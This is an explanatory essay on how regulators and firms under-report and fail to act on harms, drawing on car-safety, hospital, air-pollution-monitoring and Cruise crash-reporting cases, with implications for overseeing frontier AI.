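# Why regulators under-report harms and fail to enforce the law against them, and what this means for frontier AI

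## The steps at which a known harm goes unrecorded or unpunished

Regulators sometimes hold evidence of a harm but leave it uncounted, dispute it or do nothing about it. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had evidence of a defective ignition switch in General Motors cars for more than a decade. A driver's knee knocking the key ring could turn the switch out of the "run" position, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and air bags. According to DOT OIG's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, NHTSA received its first data on the defect in 2003. In 2007 two employees reviewed a state trooper's report that named the switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed in a fatal crash, but neither noted the link. That November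 the agency's defects office considered a proposal to investigate air-bag failures in two GM models and rejected it without recording a reason. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, 8.7 million of them in the United States. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

Several different things went wrong there. Under-reporting means that the official record holds fewer or milder harms than occurred, whether the firm, the regulator or both caused the gap. The dark figure, a term from criminology, is the number of events missing from the record. Non-enforcement means that an authority has evidence of a breach and the power to act, but takes no action that would stop or penalise the breach. Denial means that officials dispute that a harm happened, what it amounts to, or that they need to act on it. Most of what went wrong with the ignition switch came before enforcement,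 because nobody at NHTSA had worked out that the switch was the root cause.

How much blame an authority deserves for not acting depends a good deal on whether the law requires it to act once certain conditions hold (a mandatory duty) or lets it choose whether to act (a discretionary power). US car-safety law requires manufacturers to report every death and injury claim to NHTSA, and gives the agency a discretionary power to inspect their records and check that the reports are complete. Officials told the auditors that NHTSA had never used this power, and the director of the defects office said that the office relied on the "honor system". An official who leaves a discretionary power unused does not usually break any law, which is one reason non-enforcement can last for years.

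### The chain from harm to sanction

A harm must pass through seven steps before it leads to a sanction the public can read about, and the process can stop at any of them. NHTSA's files contain examples of it stopping at most of these steps.

1. Someone detects the harm. A fatal crash is hard to miss. A slow rise in illness around a factory is not.
2. Someone attributes it to a cause. An NHTSA air-bag investigator who reviewed the trooper's crash saw that the car's power had been in "accessory" mode, a key sign of the defect, and still put the failure down to the long delay between the first and last impacts.
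3. Someone records it in a form that others can find. In September 2003 a Saturn Ion driver complained that a knee against the keys had shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles an hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under "Unknown or Other" and under headlight switches.
4. Someone reports it to the regulator. One carmaker left about 1,700 death and injury claims out of its reports.
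5. The regulator classes it as a breach. This turns on definitions as much as on facts: in England, guidance and permits made unlawful sewage spills look acceptable.
6. The regulator acts on the breach, by investigating, ordering a repair, fining or prosecuting.
7. The regulator publishes the event and its own response.

Publication is the last step, but it also affects the earlier ones. The Wisconsin trooper had searched NHTSA's public website and found five complaints about 2005 Chevrolet Cobalts whose ignition had switched off on the road. Using those complaints and one wrecked car, the trooper got closer to the cause than the agency did.

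Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, describe a similar funnel for the public databases that collect harms involving AI systems, mostly from news reports. Their first four filters are the same: detection, attribution, recording, and disclosure and reporting. After that, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. They name six biases that keep events out of the databases: visibility, detection, disclosure incentive, media salience, geography and language, and victim voice. They argue that all six operate across the stages and compound. Some clearly matter most at one stage, as a firm's wish to keep quiet does at disclosure and news value does when the database picks up reports. But nearly all six affect the paper's example of a harm that is likely to go unrecorded, in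 which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises the residents of certain postcodes. No single resident has the money to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. A US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral is far more likely to be recorded.

The same paper gives a rough idea of how far off a news-based count can be. The AI Incident Database had four clear matches in 2024 and four in 2025 for self-driving car crashes on US roads that caused injury or damage. NHTSA, which requires manufacturers and operators to report such crashes, counted 526 in 2024 and 975 in 2025. The distance driven roughly doubled, from an estimated 78 million miles to 156 million, so crashes per million miles fell slightly, from about 6.7 to 6.3. The harm therefore appears flat in the database, steeply rising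 in NHTSA's count, and slightly falling per mile driven. Some of the gap between the two counts is to be expected, because most of the rise in NHTSA's figures came from crashes that damaged only property, which newspapers have little reason to cover.

An invented example shows how losses multiply when one follows another. Suppose that 1,000 harmful events happen in a year. People detect 50% of them and attribute 60% of the detected events to the right cause. Firms report 50% of those. The regulator classes 80% of the reports as breaches and acts on 10% of the breaches. The numbers left after each step are 500, 300, 150, 120 and 12:

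1,000 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 12

The regulator's files hold 150 events, so the dark figure is 850. The regulator could truthfully state in its annual report that it acted on one breach in ten, although it acted on about one harmful event in eighty. A reader cannot work out the total number of events from the files, because two thousand events and half the detection rate would have produced the same 150 reports. If detection improved to 100% and nothing else changed, reports would double to 300 even though the amount of harm had stayed the same.

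Few people have followed real harms through this many steps, though US hospitals are a partial exception. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025 by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), took harm events that an earlier review had found among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, and traced them through the hospitals' own systems. The hospitals had missed half, and narrow definitions explain much of this. Advisory Board (2025), a health-care research firm, reports that staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and that for another 18% it was not standard practice to record them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* notes that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than mild ones. Of the 94 events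 that hospitals did capture, the inspector general had enough information on 48. Hospitals investigated 17 of those and made improvements after 11. If those 48 are typical of captured events, about 11 in every 100 harm events led to any change.

The rules required hospitals to report only 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities, and hospitals reported well under that number, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. The 2025 capture rate is not evidence of progress since 2012, when HHS OIG put the figure at 14%, because the two reviews counted different things. The older review counted only events recorded in incident reporting systems, while the newer one also counted events that hospitals had found by other means, such as reviews of medical records and real-time monitoring of patients.

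### What officials deny

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) sorted denials by their content. He was writing about atrocities and the public's response to suffering, but his categories carry over well to cases involving car parts and hospital charts. Literal denial asserts that something did not happen. Interpretive denial accepts that it happened but gives it another meaning. Cohen's examples include calling forced expulsion "transfer of populations" and torture "moderate physical pressure". Implicatory denial does not dispute the facts or their usual meaning but rejects what would normally follow from them, above all that the speaker ought to do something.

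A hypothetical official at a water regulator might respond to pollution with one of three kinds of denial. Saying that the samples are clean is literal denial, which stops the process at detection or attribution. Saying that a high reading is an anomaly and not a violation is interpretive denial, which stops it when the regulator decides whether there was a breach. Saying that it is a violation but someone else's to deal with is implicatory denial, which stops it at action. People also combine these denials. When Cohen helped to document the torture of Palestinian detainees in the early 1990s, the replies were that it did not happen, that the organisation reporting it was biased, that what happened was not torture, and that it was justified anyway.

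Cohen adds that a denial can be true, as when a government says there was no massacre and there wasn't one. He also notes that calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the speaker did know. That condition matters for regulators, because confusion is always another possible explanation. NHTSA officials told the auditors that in 2007 they had been unsure under what conditions the air bags should deploy. Their ignorance was perhaps culpable, but it does not fit any of Cohen's categories. The officials in Flint, Michigan, who disputed evidence of lead in the city's water are a better fit.

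### Setting priorities and failing to enforce

The regulator in the invented example may have been right to leave 108 breaches alone, because no agency can pursue everything. In 2014 NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints from drivers. One employee read all of them first, at about 330 per working day and a few seconds each, and passed roughly a tenth to eight colleagues. He put failures that happen suddenly and without warning ahead of engine and transmission trouble, and generally dropped complaints about things like sharp door edges. Ranking complaints by severity in this way leaves most complainants without an answer, but it can still prevent more injuries than taking complaints in the order they arrive.

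An agency's inaction alone is weak evidence of regulatory failure. *Regulatory failure* (van der Heijden, 2022), a review of the academic literature, found that scholars struggle even to define the term, that an objective benchmark is typically missing, and that accusations of failure often mix analysis with rhetoric. Narrower tests work better, starting with whether the agency had a mandatory duty to act. If it did and the conditions for acting were met, its priorities are a poor excuse, because the legislature had already made the choice. If it had only a power to act, the tests are whether it had the evidence in hand and whether it had stated a priority that explains why it left the breach alone. A priority written down in advance, such as pursuing injuries before paperwork violations, explains inaction much better than a reason officials give after a disaster.

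The clearest failure by these tests is one of the auditors' lesser-known findings. In November 2004 NHTSA found that a major maker of recreational vehicles was not submitting the death and injury data that the law required. The agency had the evidence throughout but took no action until September 2014, and DOT OIG mentions no priority that would explain the ten-year delay. The ignition switch is a harder case, because whether to open an investigation was a matter of judgement and much of the evidence was scattered or misfiled. But the defects office wrote down no reason in 2007 for not opening one, and that counts against the agency. If the office had written that it had more dangerous defects to pursue, others could have challenged its ranking.

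An agency's stated priorities can also be bad. The auditors found that NHTSA favoured issues that were likely to end in a recall, which ranks cases by the chance of success rather than the harm at stake. Ranking by severity is only as reliable as the agency's records, so a lethal defect will rank low if complaints about it are filed under headlight switches. Selecting cases can cause problems even when an agency does it well. Van der Heijden notes that a regulator that lets minor violations pass too often may find it difficult to act later, because other firms will point to the precedent.

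### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Outsiders have to learn about unrecorded events from sources other than the official record. Sometimes the firm discloses them. The carmaker with the 1,700 missing claims told NHTSA about them in October 2014, about three years after two NHTSA employees had telephoned to ask about inconsistencies in its data. Sometimes an auditor gets access to the agency's internal files, or a reviewer makes a second, independent count, as happened with the hospitals. Lawsuits, leaks and reporters reveal other cases. Much of what scholars know comes from disasters and the inquiries that follow them.

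*Learning from Regulatory Disasters* (Black, 2014) explains that regulatory systems can contain many "latent" failures that become apparent only when something explodes or collapses, or when enough small losses accumulate for someone to see the pattern. Black studies five disasters: leaking buildings in New Zealand, the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the 2008 rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout and the 2010 Pike River mine explosion. She chose them because they were uncontroversial examples and an independent body had investigated each one at length. This is a sensible way to get rich detail, but it means that every regulator in the sample had already failed in public.

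Public inquiries tend to follow disasters, which limits what their cases can prove. The US agency that oversaw Deepwater Horizon both collected royalties from offshore drilling and policed its safety, and the inquiry partly blamed the disaster on that conflict of interest. That may be right, but other regulators may have similar conflicts and never have a blowout, and nobody holds a long public inquiry into them. The cases also lean towards harms that are sudden, deadly and easy to see, as the AI incident databases do, while slow or scattered harms probably go unrecorded the most. In hindsight, the trooper's report in the GM case looks like an unmissable clue, but it was one of some 2,000 death and injury reports that the company filed on the affected cars between 2003 and 2013.

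Inquiries into disasters are therefore good evidence of how a regulator comes to miss or ignore a harm, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. The hospital study is better evidence of frequency than any number of inquiries, because its reviewers started from a sample of patients rather than a list of scandals.

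## Monitoring run by those with an interest in the result

The reviewers who studied US hospitals could estimate how much harm the hospitals had missed because the reviewers counted it themselves. Satellites make a similar check on air pollution possible almost everywhere, every day. Official pollution readings often come from self-monitoring, in which the body whose compliance is in question collects the data. That body usually wants the readings to be low, but it does not control the satellites, so researchers can compare its readings with an independent measurement of the same place on the same day. Few other harms can be checked this way, so air pollution provides the best evidence on self-monitoring.

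The satellite record is too crude to prove that one station's reading was false on a particular day. A ground station typically draws air through a filter for 24 hours, and a laboratory then weighs what the filter caught. One widely used NASA instrument instead measures how much the particles in the whole column of air beneath it dim the sunlight. It passes once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and its readings cover squares about 10 kilometres across. Over thousands of readings, the satellite's errors largely cancel out, as long as they are unrelated to whether anyone was tampering.

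### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particles in outdoor air, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county meets them. If a county exceeds the limits, its factories face more inspections and larger fines, new plants must use the lowest-emission technology regardless of cost, and the EPA can eventually block almost any highway project or grant there.

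Measuring particles takes a lot of manual work, so the EPA let many sites do it only one day in six. By the agency's 1993 figures, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and $41,000 to run daily, so the schedule saved about $12 million a year across some 600 sites. At the end of each year, the EPA published a calendar of the next year's monitoring days.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used this calendar as an experiment. Wind and rain do not follow a six-day cycle, and the monitoring day falls on every day of the week equally often. If the air around these sites had a six-day cycle, the monitoring schedule would be about the only thing that could explain it. The analysis rests on one equation:

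log(particles at a site on a given day) = β × (1 if the day is unmonitored, 0 if it is monitored) + controls

Across 1,193 sites in 563 counties between 2001 and 2013, pollution was about 1.6% higher when nobody was measuring it. It was flat over the five unmonitored days and dipped sharply on the sixth, when it was monitored.

A gap of 1.6% is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but this average includes many places that had no reason to worry about their readings. The gap was over 7% when a county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when the county was far below the limit.

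Chance and coincidence do not explain this well. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. He also looked at 490 sites that closed. The gap around them was about 2.1% while they operated, and it disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the rest. The unmonitored days were therefore the normal ones, and somebody had been holding pollution down on the days that made up the official record.

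Zou could not observe who was responsible, but local governments seem to be partly responsible. A factory does not usually have last month's readings from the public monitors, and one factory cutting back would do little in an area with many polluters. Local agencies have both the readings and air quality forecasts. When they expect bad air, they also issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and save energy. In 346 cities and other areas between 2004 and 2013, agencies were about 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitoring day than on another day.

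That finding shows that local governments responded to the monitoring schedule, but their warnings can't explain much of the gap. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and an earlier study in the San Francisco Bay Area found that warnings cut traffic by only 3% to 3.5%. Industry probably contributed more, since the gap was largest in counties with many makers of wood products, a polluting industry whose plants often run below capacity and can presumably postpone a day's work. It is unknown whether officials asked them to do so.

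The obvious remedy is to measure more often. At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at those far from any daily monitor. Continuous monitors would eliminate unmonitored days. In 2021 Zou calculated that, at the rate the United States was then installing them, its fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

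### Monitors that stop when bad air is coming

Daily monitoring only helps if the monitor is running. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days as political revenge, in what became known as "Bridgegate". A state-run monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around the resulting traffic jam, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began on 6 September, three days before the lanes closed, so its timing is about equally consistent with a malfunction and a planned shutdown.

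Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) could not determine what happened that week, so in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* they examined whether this monitor and others tended to stop working when the local agency expected bad air.

States have room to do this. The EPA typically lets a monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings in each three-month period, and it ignores the missing days, which amounts to assuming that they were like the others. An invented example shows how much that can hide. Suppose a monitor has 90 scheduled days in a quarter. The concentration of PM2.5 (particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres) is 12 micrograms on 68 of the days and 30 on the other 22. The true average is above the limit of 15:

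(68 × 12 + 22 × 30) / 90 = 16.4

If the agency skips the 22 bad days, it records an average of 12 and still meets the EPA's target for complete data.

Mu and colleagues set out the agency's incentives in a simple model. The agency decides how many violating days (v) and how many compliant days (c) to report out of N days in total, and it tries to keep the following sum as small as possible:

fine(v) + penalty for missing days(N − v − c) + cost per reading × (v + c)

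Each additional violation adds more to the fine than the one before, and each additional missing day adds more to the penalty. An agency facing these charges reports its compliant days first and starts to report violations only when the penalty for more missing days becomes too high. It reports everything only if the penalty for the first missing day exceeds the cost of a reading plus the fine for the last violation. A rule that allows a quarter of the readings to be missing sets the penalty for the first missing day at about zero, so under the model an agency with violations will hide some of them.

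To test this on real monitors, Mu and colleagues used public pollution alerts to identify when an agency expected bad air, because agencies base the alerts on their own forecasts. Jersey City had 21 separate alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. For the week around each alert, the researchers calculated the share of scheduled days on which the firehouse monitor produced a reading, and compared it with the share 11 to 30 days before and after. The share was normally 88%. It was 10 percentage points lower in alert weeks, and nearly 29 points lower on the alert day and the day before, a fall of 33%. Because 21 episodes is a small sample, the researchers also assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of these trials produced a difference as large as the one in the real alert weeks.

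They then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. They flagged a monitor if its result had at most a 5% probability of arising by chance, so chance alone would produce about 68 flags. A flag on a single monitor is therefore weak evidence, and the pattern across monitors is more informative. The excess flags came from monitors that went offline more often around alerts, and there was no similar excess of monitors that went offline less often. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors. In the Phoenix area the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors and very few flags. Some clustering would happen anyway, because monitors in one city share alert dates and weather. But the flag rate was also 6.6 percentage points higher in counties violating federal limits, which had the most to gain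 from missing readings.

When Mu and colleagues showed their results to EPA officials, the officials suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This would explain why readings began to drop out a few days before the alerts. It explains less well why monitors were still offline on the alert day itself, when the agency would presumably want them working, or why the pattern was more common in counties that were breaking the limits. The researchers also considered whether bad weather was disabling the equipment, but weather data did not help predict missing readings. Shutdowns meant to avoid recording pollution seem the more likely explanation for the clusters, but they cannot be distinguished from badly planned maintenance by timing alone.

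The motive makes no difference to the accuracy of the record. Mu and colleagues estimated that PM2.5 would have exceeded 15 micrograms on 23% of the flagged monitors' missing days. Pollution was therefore unremarkable on most of those days, but it was high often enough that leaving out the missing days lowered the recorded average. At the other monitors, estimated pollution on missing days was similar to pollution on other days.

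The estimates also suggest that the EPA could cheaply fill each gap with a calculated value instead of ignoring it. An average of other monitors within 20 miles, weighted towards the closest, explained 81% of the variation in real readings, but it could fill only 39% of the gaps because many monitors have no others nearby. Models that use satellite data can fill all of them. If the EPA filled the gaps, an agency would gain little by turning a monitor off before a day of high pollution.

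### Automatic monitors in China

China went further and took much of the monitoring away from local officials. City leaders had been under pressure since 2005 to meet national environmental targets, which counted towards their promotion, while their own governments collected the pollution data. As part of a "war on pollution" that began in 2013, the central government had stations installed in nearly every city to record and report pollution automatically.

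Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic. The date of the change differed from city to city, which gave them 654 separate comparisons. Reported PM10 (particles smaller than 10 micrometres) rose by 35% immediately and stayed at the higher level. Actual pollution cannot have risen that much in each city on the very day its monitoring changed, since those days differed. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had shown about 74% of the true level (1 / 1.35).

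A change of instrument can shift readings without dishonesty, so the size of the jump does not measure lying exactly. But Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, and there is no obvious reason for a purely technical difference to follow local income. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after automation, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they believed the false figures.

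Better data led to some improvement in air quality. Axbard and Deng (2024), in *Informed Enforcement*, found that the new monitors increased enforcement against local firms, improved its targeting and reduced pollution overall. But local governments also learned where the monitors were. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite data to show that pollution next to automatic monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas further away. People living near a monitor benefited, but a city's readings made its air look better than it was.

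Some officials cheated more directly, by changing the air that reached an automatic station's sensor. The environment ministry reported that spraying water near the sensors was a common tactic. In the city of Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became implausibly low, and put it back when pollution rose. City environmental bureaus still operated and maintained the stations then, so their staff could easily tamper with them.

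### Contractors who wanted other work

The central government then took the stations away from the cities and gave them to third-party monitors, outside contractors that measured pollution for the ministry. In late 2015 it divided the roughly 1,500 national stations into 12 lots and awarded two lots to each of six firms. Most provinces were split between two lots, and no firm could hold both. No firm monitored a city where it or a subsidiary was registered. The ministry paid all the operating costs, so cities did not pay the firms that monitored them.

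The rules still allowed a city to buy other goods and services from the firm that monitored it. The six firms were major suppliers of environmental equipment, and local environmental bureaus regularly bought equipment and services for their own additional stations in industrial zones and less urban areas. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), a working paper, covers 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract with its monitor in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, against a base rate of 12.5%.

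Those figures cover only pairs of cities and firms that did business at least once in the period. Among all possible pairs, the chance of a purchase rose by 1.2 percentage points on a base of 0.9%. The chance more than doubled in both cases, but most cities did not buy from their monitors. Among cities that bought from any of the six firms, only 39% ever bought from their own monitor.

In the cities that did, PM2.5 readings at the national stations dropped by about 5.4% after the first contract, while the satellite estimate did not change. The satellite result is precise enough to rule out a fall of more than about 3%. However, this satellite dataset has an original resolution of roughly 50 kilometres, so it could miss a real clean-up confined to the streets around a station, which is what Yang and colleagues had found local governments doing. Fisman and colleagues therefore repeated the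 comparison with 1-kilometre satellite data from within 5 and 10 kilometres of the stations, and again found no change. That makes interference at the sensor the more likely explanation.

Nobody has caught the firms doing this, so the case against them rests on the pattern in the data. Contracts with monitors jumped as soon as the reform began. If cities had been getting to know their contractors and liking their work, one would expect a gradual rise, and that would not explain the lower pollution readings. Nor did the readings start to fall before the contracts, as one would expect if cities were rewarding firms that already reported low figures. The rise in contracts also came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was 57 or younger at the 2018 National People's Congress and so still eligible for promotion. There was no such effect for secretaries aged 58 and over, whose careers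 were nearly finished.

Someone may have lowered the readings by spraying water around the monitoring stations on dry days. Rain washes particles out of the air and normally lowers readings, but it made less difference to PM2.5 readings after a city had signed with its monitor, as one would expect if the stations were already being sprayed. The paper offers this explanation only as a suggestion.

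Lower readings also led regulators to penalise polluters near the stations less often. Before the contracts, local regulators penalised about 3% of the polluting plants in the sample for air pollution in any one quarter. Afterwards, that rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points for plants within 15 kilometres of a station and rose for plants 30 to 45 kilometres away, a relative fall of 2.2 points for the nearer plants. Plants near stations tend to be larger and dirtier, so regulators were shifting their attention away from the plants that needed it more. Penalties for water, noise and soil pollution did not shift in this way.

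Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in the more polluted cities, these contracts undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from better monitoring. That range is very rough, because they divided their own figure by Axbard and Deng's estimate of the gains from the earlier switch to real-time monitors, and the cities that signed contracts were dirtier to begin with.

### Auditors who no longer answered to the plant

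In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year field experiment there to find out what would happen if the auditors no longer depended on the plants. (Their separate experiment with the state's own inspections concerned the regulator's capacity, not the auditors' independence.)

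Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true emissions were typically higher. Honest measurements of many plants would be spread across both sides of the limit, so a cluster just below it suggests that auditors chose figures that would let the plants pass. A plant that disliked an honest report could hire a different auditor the next year, so honest auditors would lose business to those who reported what plants wanted.

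The experiment changed four things for the plants in the treatment group:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- The auditors' fees came from a central pool, so a plant could not withhold payment for a bad result.
- A second team went back to some plants and measured again, which gave auditors a reason to actually take the readings.
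- Auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate they were, so a false report that the second team caught would cost the auditor money.

Auditors in the treatment group reported more truthfully, and they falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. Enough plants then cleaned up to produce a measurable fall in emissions, because a plant that could no longer buy a passing grade had to pollute less or risk a penalty. This result matters most for regulation because it shows that the false reports had been allowing plants to pollute more.

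Plants were assigned at random, so the comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than anything from China or the United States. But it tested the four changes together, so it does not by itself show how much each one contributed. Two years is also too short to show whether auditors and plants would eventually have found a way around the new rules, as Chinese cities seem to have done in the months after theirs.

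### Who chooses, who pays and who rechecks

Comparing Gujarat with China suggests which parts of the package are necessary. In both places, someone other than the monitored party chose the monitor, which removed the most direct form of pressure. The Chinese case shows that this is not enough, because some cities apparently won over monitors they could not dismiss or replace.

The Chinese design failed because the cities could still pay the monitors for other things, even though the ministry paid for the monitoring. A firm deciding how to treat a customer will consider all the business it hopes to get from that customer. A rule about who pays therefore has to cover every contract between a monitor and the body it monitors, probably including contracts for some time after the monitoring ends. Fisman and colleagues raise this option but note that it might have put firms off bidding for the monitoring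 work. A regulator may have to pay monitors more to make up for the customers they give up.

Rechecking is probably the most important of the three, although no study has tested it separately. Changing who chooses and who pays the monitor weakens the motive to shade a result, but a second measurement can catch the shading whatever the motive. The monitored party must not be able to predict the second measurement, since the published calendar in Zou's study shows what happens when the date of a check is known a year ahead. Somebody also has to lose something when the two measurements disagree. Satellites passed over Chinese cities throughout the three years that Fisman and colleagues studied, and the gap between the two sets of readings still grew, even though it could have been found.

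Air pollution is also easy to check, because NASA has already paid for the second measurement. For most other harms, including any that an outside evaluator might miss in an AI model, the regulator would have to pay a second team to repeat some of the first team's work. Regulators looking for savings will be tempted to cut that expense first, because nobody can tell an honest monitor from a dishonest one without checking.

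## Why firms report less than they know

Few regulators have the resources to repeat a firm's measurements, and many accidents happen where only the firm and the victim see them. Regulators therefore often require firms to report their own accidents. Whether a firm complies depends partly on whether it expects to be worse off staying silent than reporting.

### What concealment costs

A firm that looks only to its own interest reports a harm when

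R < q(P + D)

R is the cost of reporting, which may include an investigation, a recall and bad publicity, and q is the chance that someone discovers the concealment. P is the penalty for concealment, and D is the further damage that follows discovery, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a licence or customers. Costs that the firm will bear whether or not it reports, such as compensation to a victim who is already suing, do not affect its choice.

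Take an invented firm for which reporting would cost $2 million. The chance of discovery is 0.3, the penalty is $1 million and the further damage is $4 million. Concealment then costs the firm, on average:

0.3 × ($1 million + $4 million) = $1.5 million

That is half a million dollars less than reporting, so the firm conceals. If the chance of discovery rises to 0.5, concealment costs $2.5 million and the firm reports.

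The regulator could also get the firm to report without discovering more than it does now. With q still at 0.3, a penalty above about $2.7 million would be enough. So would any concession that cut the cost of reporting below $1.5 million, such as a smaller fine for firms that come forward.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement and found two advantages. The regulator saves the expense of detecting the people who report, and those people face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one. Regulators can also offer a discount for reporting without encouraging carelessness. If a firm expects to lose $1.5 million on average by hiding a harm, the certainty of losing slightly less by reporting it gives the firm almost as much reason to prevent the harm.

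To set the discount correctly, though, the regulator needs to know q, and its own files contain only the harms that came to light.

### Estimating what is missing

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has tags. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of injuries from two lists, such as employers' logs and insurance claims.

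Suppose one list has 600 names, the other has 500, and 400 names appear on both. The second list contains two-thirds of the people on the first (400 / 600). If it also contains two-thirds of all injured people, its 500 names imply a total of 750:

600 × 500 / 400 = 750

The two lists together contain 700 different people (600 + 500 − 400), so about 50 are on neither.

This assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. Real lists often aren't independent, because a serious injury is more likely to be on both. Suppose there were really 900 injuries, and both lists include all 300 serious ones. Of the 600 minor ones, the first list includes half and the second a third, so 100 appear on both by chance. The lists then have 600 and 500 names with 400 in common, as before, and the formula still gives 750. But 200 injuries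 are missing from both lists, four times the formula's estimate of 50.

The estimate can also be too high. If workers who claim on one insurance scheme tend not to claim on another, the overlap is too small, which raises the estimate. Clerical mistakes also raise it. If misspelled names hide 50 of the 400 matches, the estimate rises from 750 to 857.

The main official count of US workplace injuries comes from a federal survey that relies on employers' own logs. Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched the survey with other records in Michigan, including workers' compensation claims. They found that the national system missed 61% of the recorded injuries and illnesses. The figure rose to as much as 68% with capture-recapture, which adds an estimate of the cases missing from every source.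 At that rate, the true number was about three times the official one.

The higher figure depends on the assumption of independence, and it may still be too low, because an employer who discourages a worker from claiming compensation is probably also less likely to enter the injury in the log. The Michigan data cover one state around the year 2000, so they are better evidence that the undercount can be very large than of its size today. They also do not show how much of the undercount was deliberate, since some workers never tell their employer they are hurt.

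### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

US crash-reporting rules for automated cars are a good test of self-reporting because the cars record much of what happens. In June 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

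On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a majority-owned subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The rules at the time required a firm to report a crash like this within one day of learning of it, with a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement Cruise later signed, Cruise left the dragging out of both its report of 3 October and its ten-day report of 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November.

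Yet Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, before it filed the first report. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office's November 2024 announcement of a criminal settlement, adds that Cruise employees had tried to show NHTSA the video in a call that morning. Technical problems stopped the part with the dragging from playing, and the employees did not mention the dragging in their spoken summary.

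Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. SFist (2024), a San Francisco news site, reports a further $112,500 fine from the state's utilities regulator, for a total of about $2.1 million. The consent order does not explain how NHTSA set the $1.5 million penalty. The first report went uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. Applying the maximum daily fine that NHTSA quoted in 2025, $27,874, to each of those periods gives a similar total.

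The other losses were much larger. Fortune (2024) reports that California's motor vehicle department revoked Cruise's licence, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. According to SFist, the injured woman reportedly settled for $8 million to $12 million. The crash itself gave the state reason to doubt the cars and gave the woman a claim, so concealment does not account for all of these losses. But even a modest share of the damage to Cruise's business would exceed the fines, which suggests that D can matter much more than P for a company that needs a licence to operate.

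Under the formula, Cruise had little reason to leave out the dragging, because NHTSA already had the video and q was therefore close to 1. But the formula treats a firm as a single careful decision-maker, so it fits badly when a few employees write a report in a hurry while worrying about the next day's headlines. The omission was more than bad drafting, since Cruise admitted to filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation. Penalties on the company may affect such decisions less than consequences for the people who make them. The U.S. Attorney's Office counted it in Cruise's favour that the employees responsible no longer worked there.

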